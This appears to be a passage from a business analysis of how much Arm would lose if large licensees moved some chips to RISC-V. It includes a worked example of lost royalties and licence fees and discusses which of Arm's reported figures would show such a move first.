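The royalty is too small to justify that work. Suppose Amazon pays Arm $200 for each 192-core Graviton5 chip. That is about $1.04 per core over the chip's whole life, or about $1,040 for a customer that rents 1,000 cores. An engineer who costs $400,000 a year costs about $1,600 a day, so even one day of work on the move would cost more than the royalty it saved.

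Amazon would bear some of the cost too. It would have to keep running Arm-based servers for customers who refused to move, and some customers might choose another cloud instead of adapting their programs. Amazon could avoid this by starting with processors that run only its own software, such as those that manage storage and networking. Google can also decide for itself when to move Gmail or YouTube, but it would lose some of the benefit of its recent work to run its applications on Arm.

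Moving software from Arm to another type of processor should be easier than moving it from x86 to Arm. Software that runs on both x86 and Arm has fewer parts that depend on one type of processor, and programmers have already set up tests for more than one. Coding agents could reduce the work further. Even so, a cloud company would need a stronger reason than royalties to leave Arm, such as a much better RISC-V processor or evidence that Arm was keeping its best designs for itself.

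### If one large licensee moved a quarter of its chips

Suppose a licensee sells $8 billion of chips a year and pays Arm a 5% royalty, or $400 million. If its licence fees are in the same proportion to royalties as those of Arm's customers overall in FY2026, it also pays about $350 million a year in licence fees. In spring 2027 it decides to move a quarter of its sales to RISC-V, starting with products that run its own software. It licenses a ready-made core, so its first new chips ship three years later. The example assumes that its total sales stay the same and that it cuts its licence fees by a quarter at its next renewal.

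| Fiscal year | What the licensee does | Royalties Arm loses | Licence fees Arm loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| FY2028 | Starts designing RISC-V chips | $0 | $0 |
| FY2029 | Renews its Arm licences for fewer products | $0 | $88 million |
| FY2030 | Tests the chips and adapts its software | $0 | $88 million |
| FY2031 | Moves the first eighth of its sales | $50 million | $88 million |
| FY2032 | Completes the move to a quarter | $100 million | $88 million |

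Arm would lose $138 million in FY2031, or 1.4% of its $10 billion target for the IP business. By FY2032 it would be losing $188 million a year, nearly all of it gross profit. To replace that profit at a 40% gross margin, Arm would need about $470 million of extra chip sales a year. It could easily absorb the loss if its chip business were near its target, but the problem would be more serious if several large licensees made the same decision.

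The $88 million in licence fees is probably too high, because Arm's licence revenue includes SoftBank's payments for design services. A subscriber to a wide range of Arm's designs might also pay nearly the same fee if it used fewer of them. Arm would then lose almost no revenue until the new chips shipped.

### Which figures would show a departure first

The first public sign that a large licensee was reducing its dependence on Arm would probably be its announcement of a RISC-V server chip. Companies often present server processors a year or two before they ship them, as Qualcomm did with the C1000, so investors would have warning well before Arm's royalties fell.

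A licensee's cutback would show up in Arm's licence figures before its royalties. If the licensee in the example had already cut its fees by $88 million, the annual value of Arm's licence contracts would have grown by about 6.5% in the year to September 2026 instead of 12%. Investors could notice this slowdown one or two years after the licensee's decision, depending on when its contract came up for renewal. They would not know which customer had caused it, and one large new contract could hide it.

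In the example, royalties would start to fall only after about three years, and the loss would be hard to see in Arm's results. Once the move was complete, Arm would lose $25 million a quarter, which is less than the $45 million drop between two recent quarters. Arm reported royalties of $715 million for April to June 2026 and $670 million for July to September, when phone sales were weak. Arm also estimates royalties before licensees report their shipments, which can delay the evidence by another quarter.

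Royalties from a single market would be more useful than the total, but fast growth can hide a customer's partial departure in one market too. According to AlphaSense, the data center royalties Nvidia pays Arm are rising quickly, which could mask a fall in another customer's. If data center royalties were on course to double and a customer that supplied a fifth of them moved a quarter of its chips away from Arm, data center royalties would still grow by 90%.

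The number of chips shipped can also be misleading. In July to September 2026, licensees reported shipping more than 10 billion Arm-based chips in a single quarter for the first time, according to 凤凰网. The average royalty was about 7 cents per chip. If companies moved a billion small controllers off Arm, each earning it 2 cents, shipments would fall by about a tenth but Arm would lose only $20 million. Arm would lose $100 million if a company moved just 10 million phone chips that cost $200 each and carried a 5% royalty, though shipments would fall by only 0.1%.

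None of these figures showed licensees leaving Arm in large numbers by November 2026. Chip shipments were up by 1.5 billion, or about 18%, on the year before, and licence contracts were still growing in value. But a licensee that decided to leave when Arm launched the AGI CPU would have had only eight months, too little time to design a replacement and, in many cases, too little to reach its next licence renewal.
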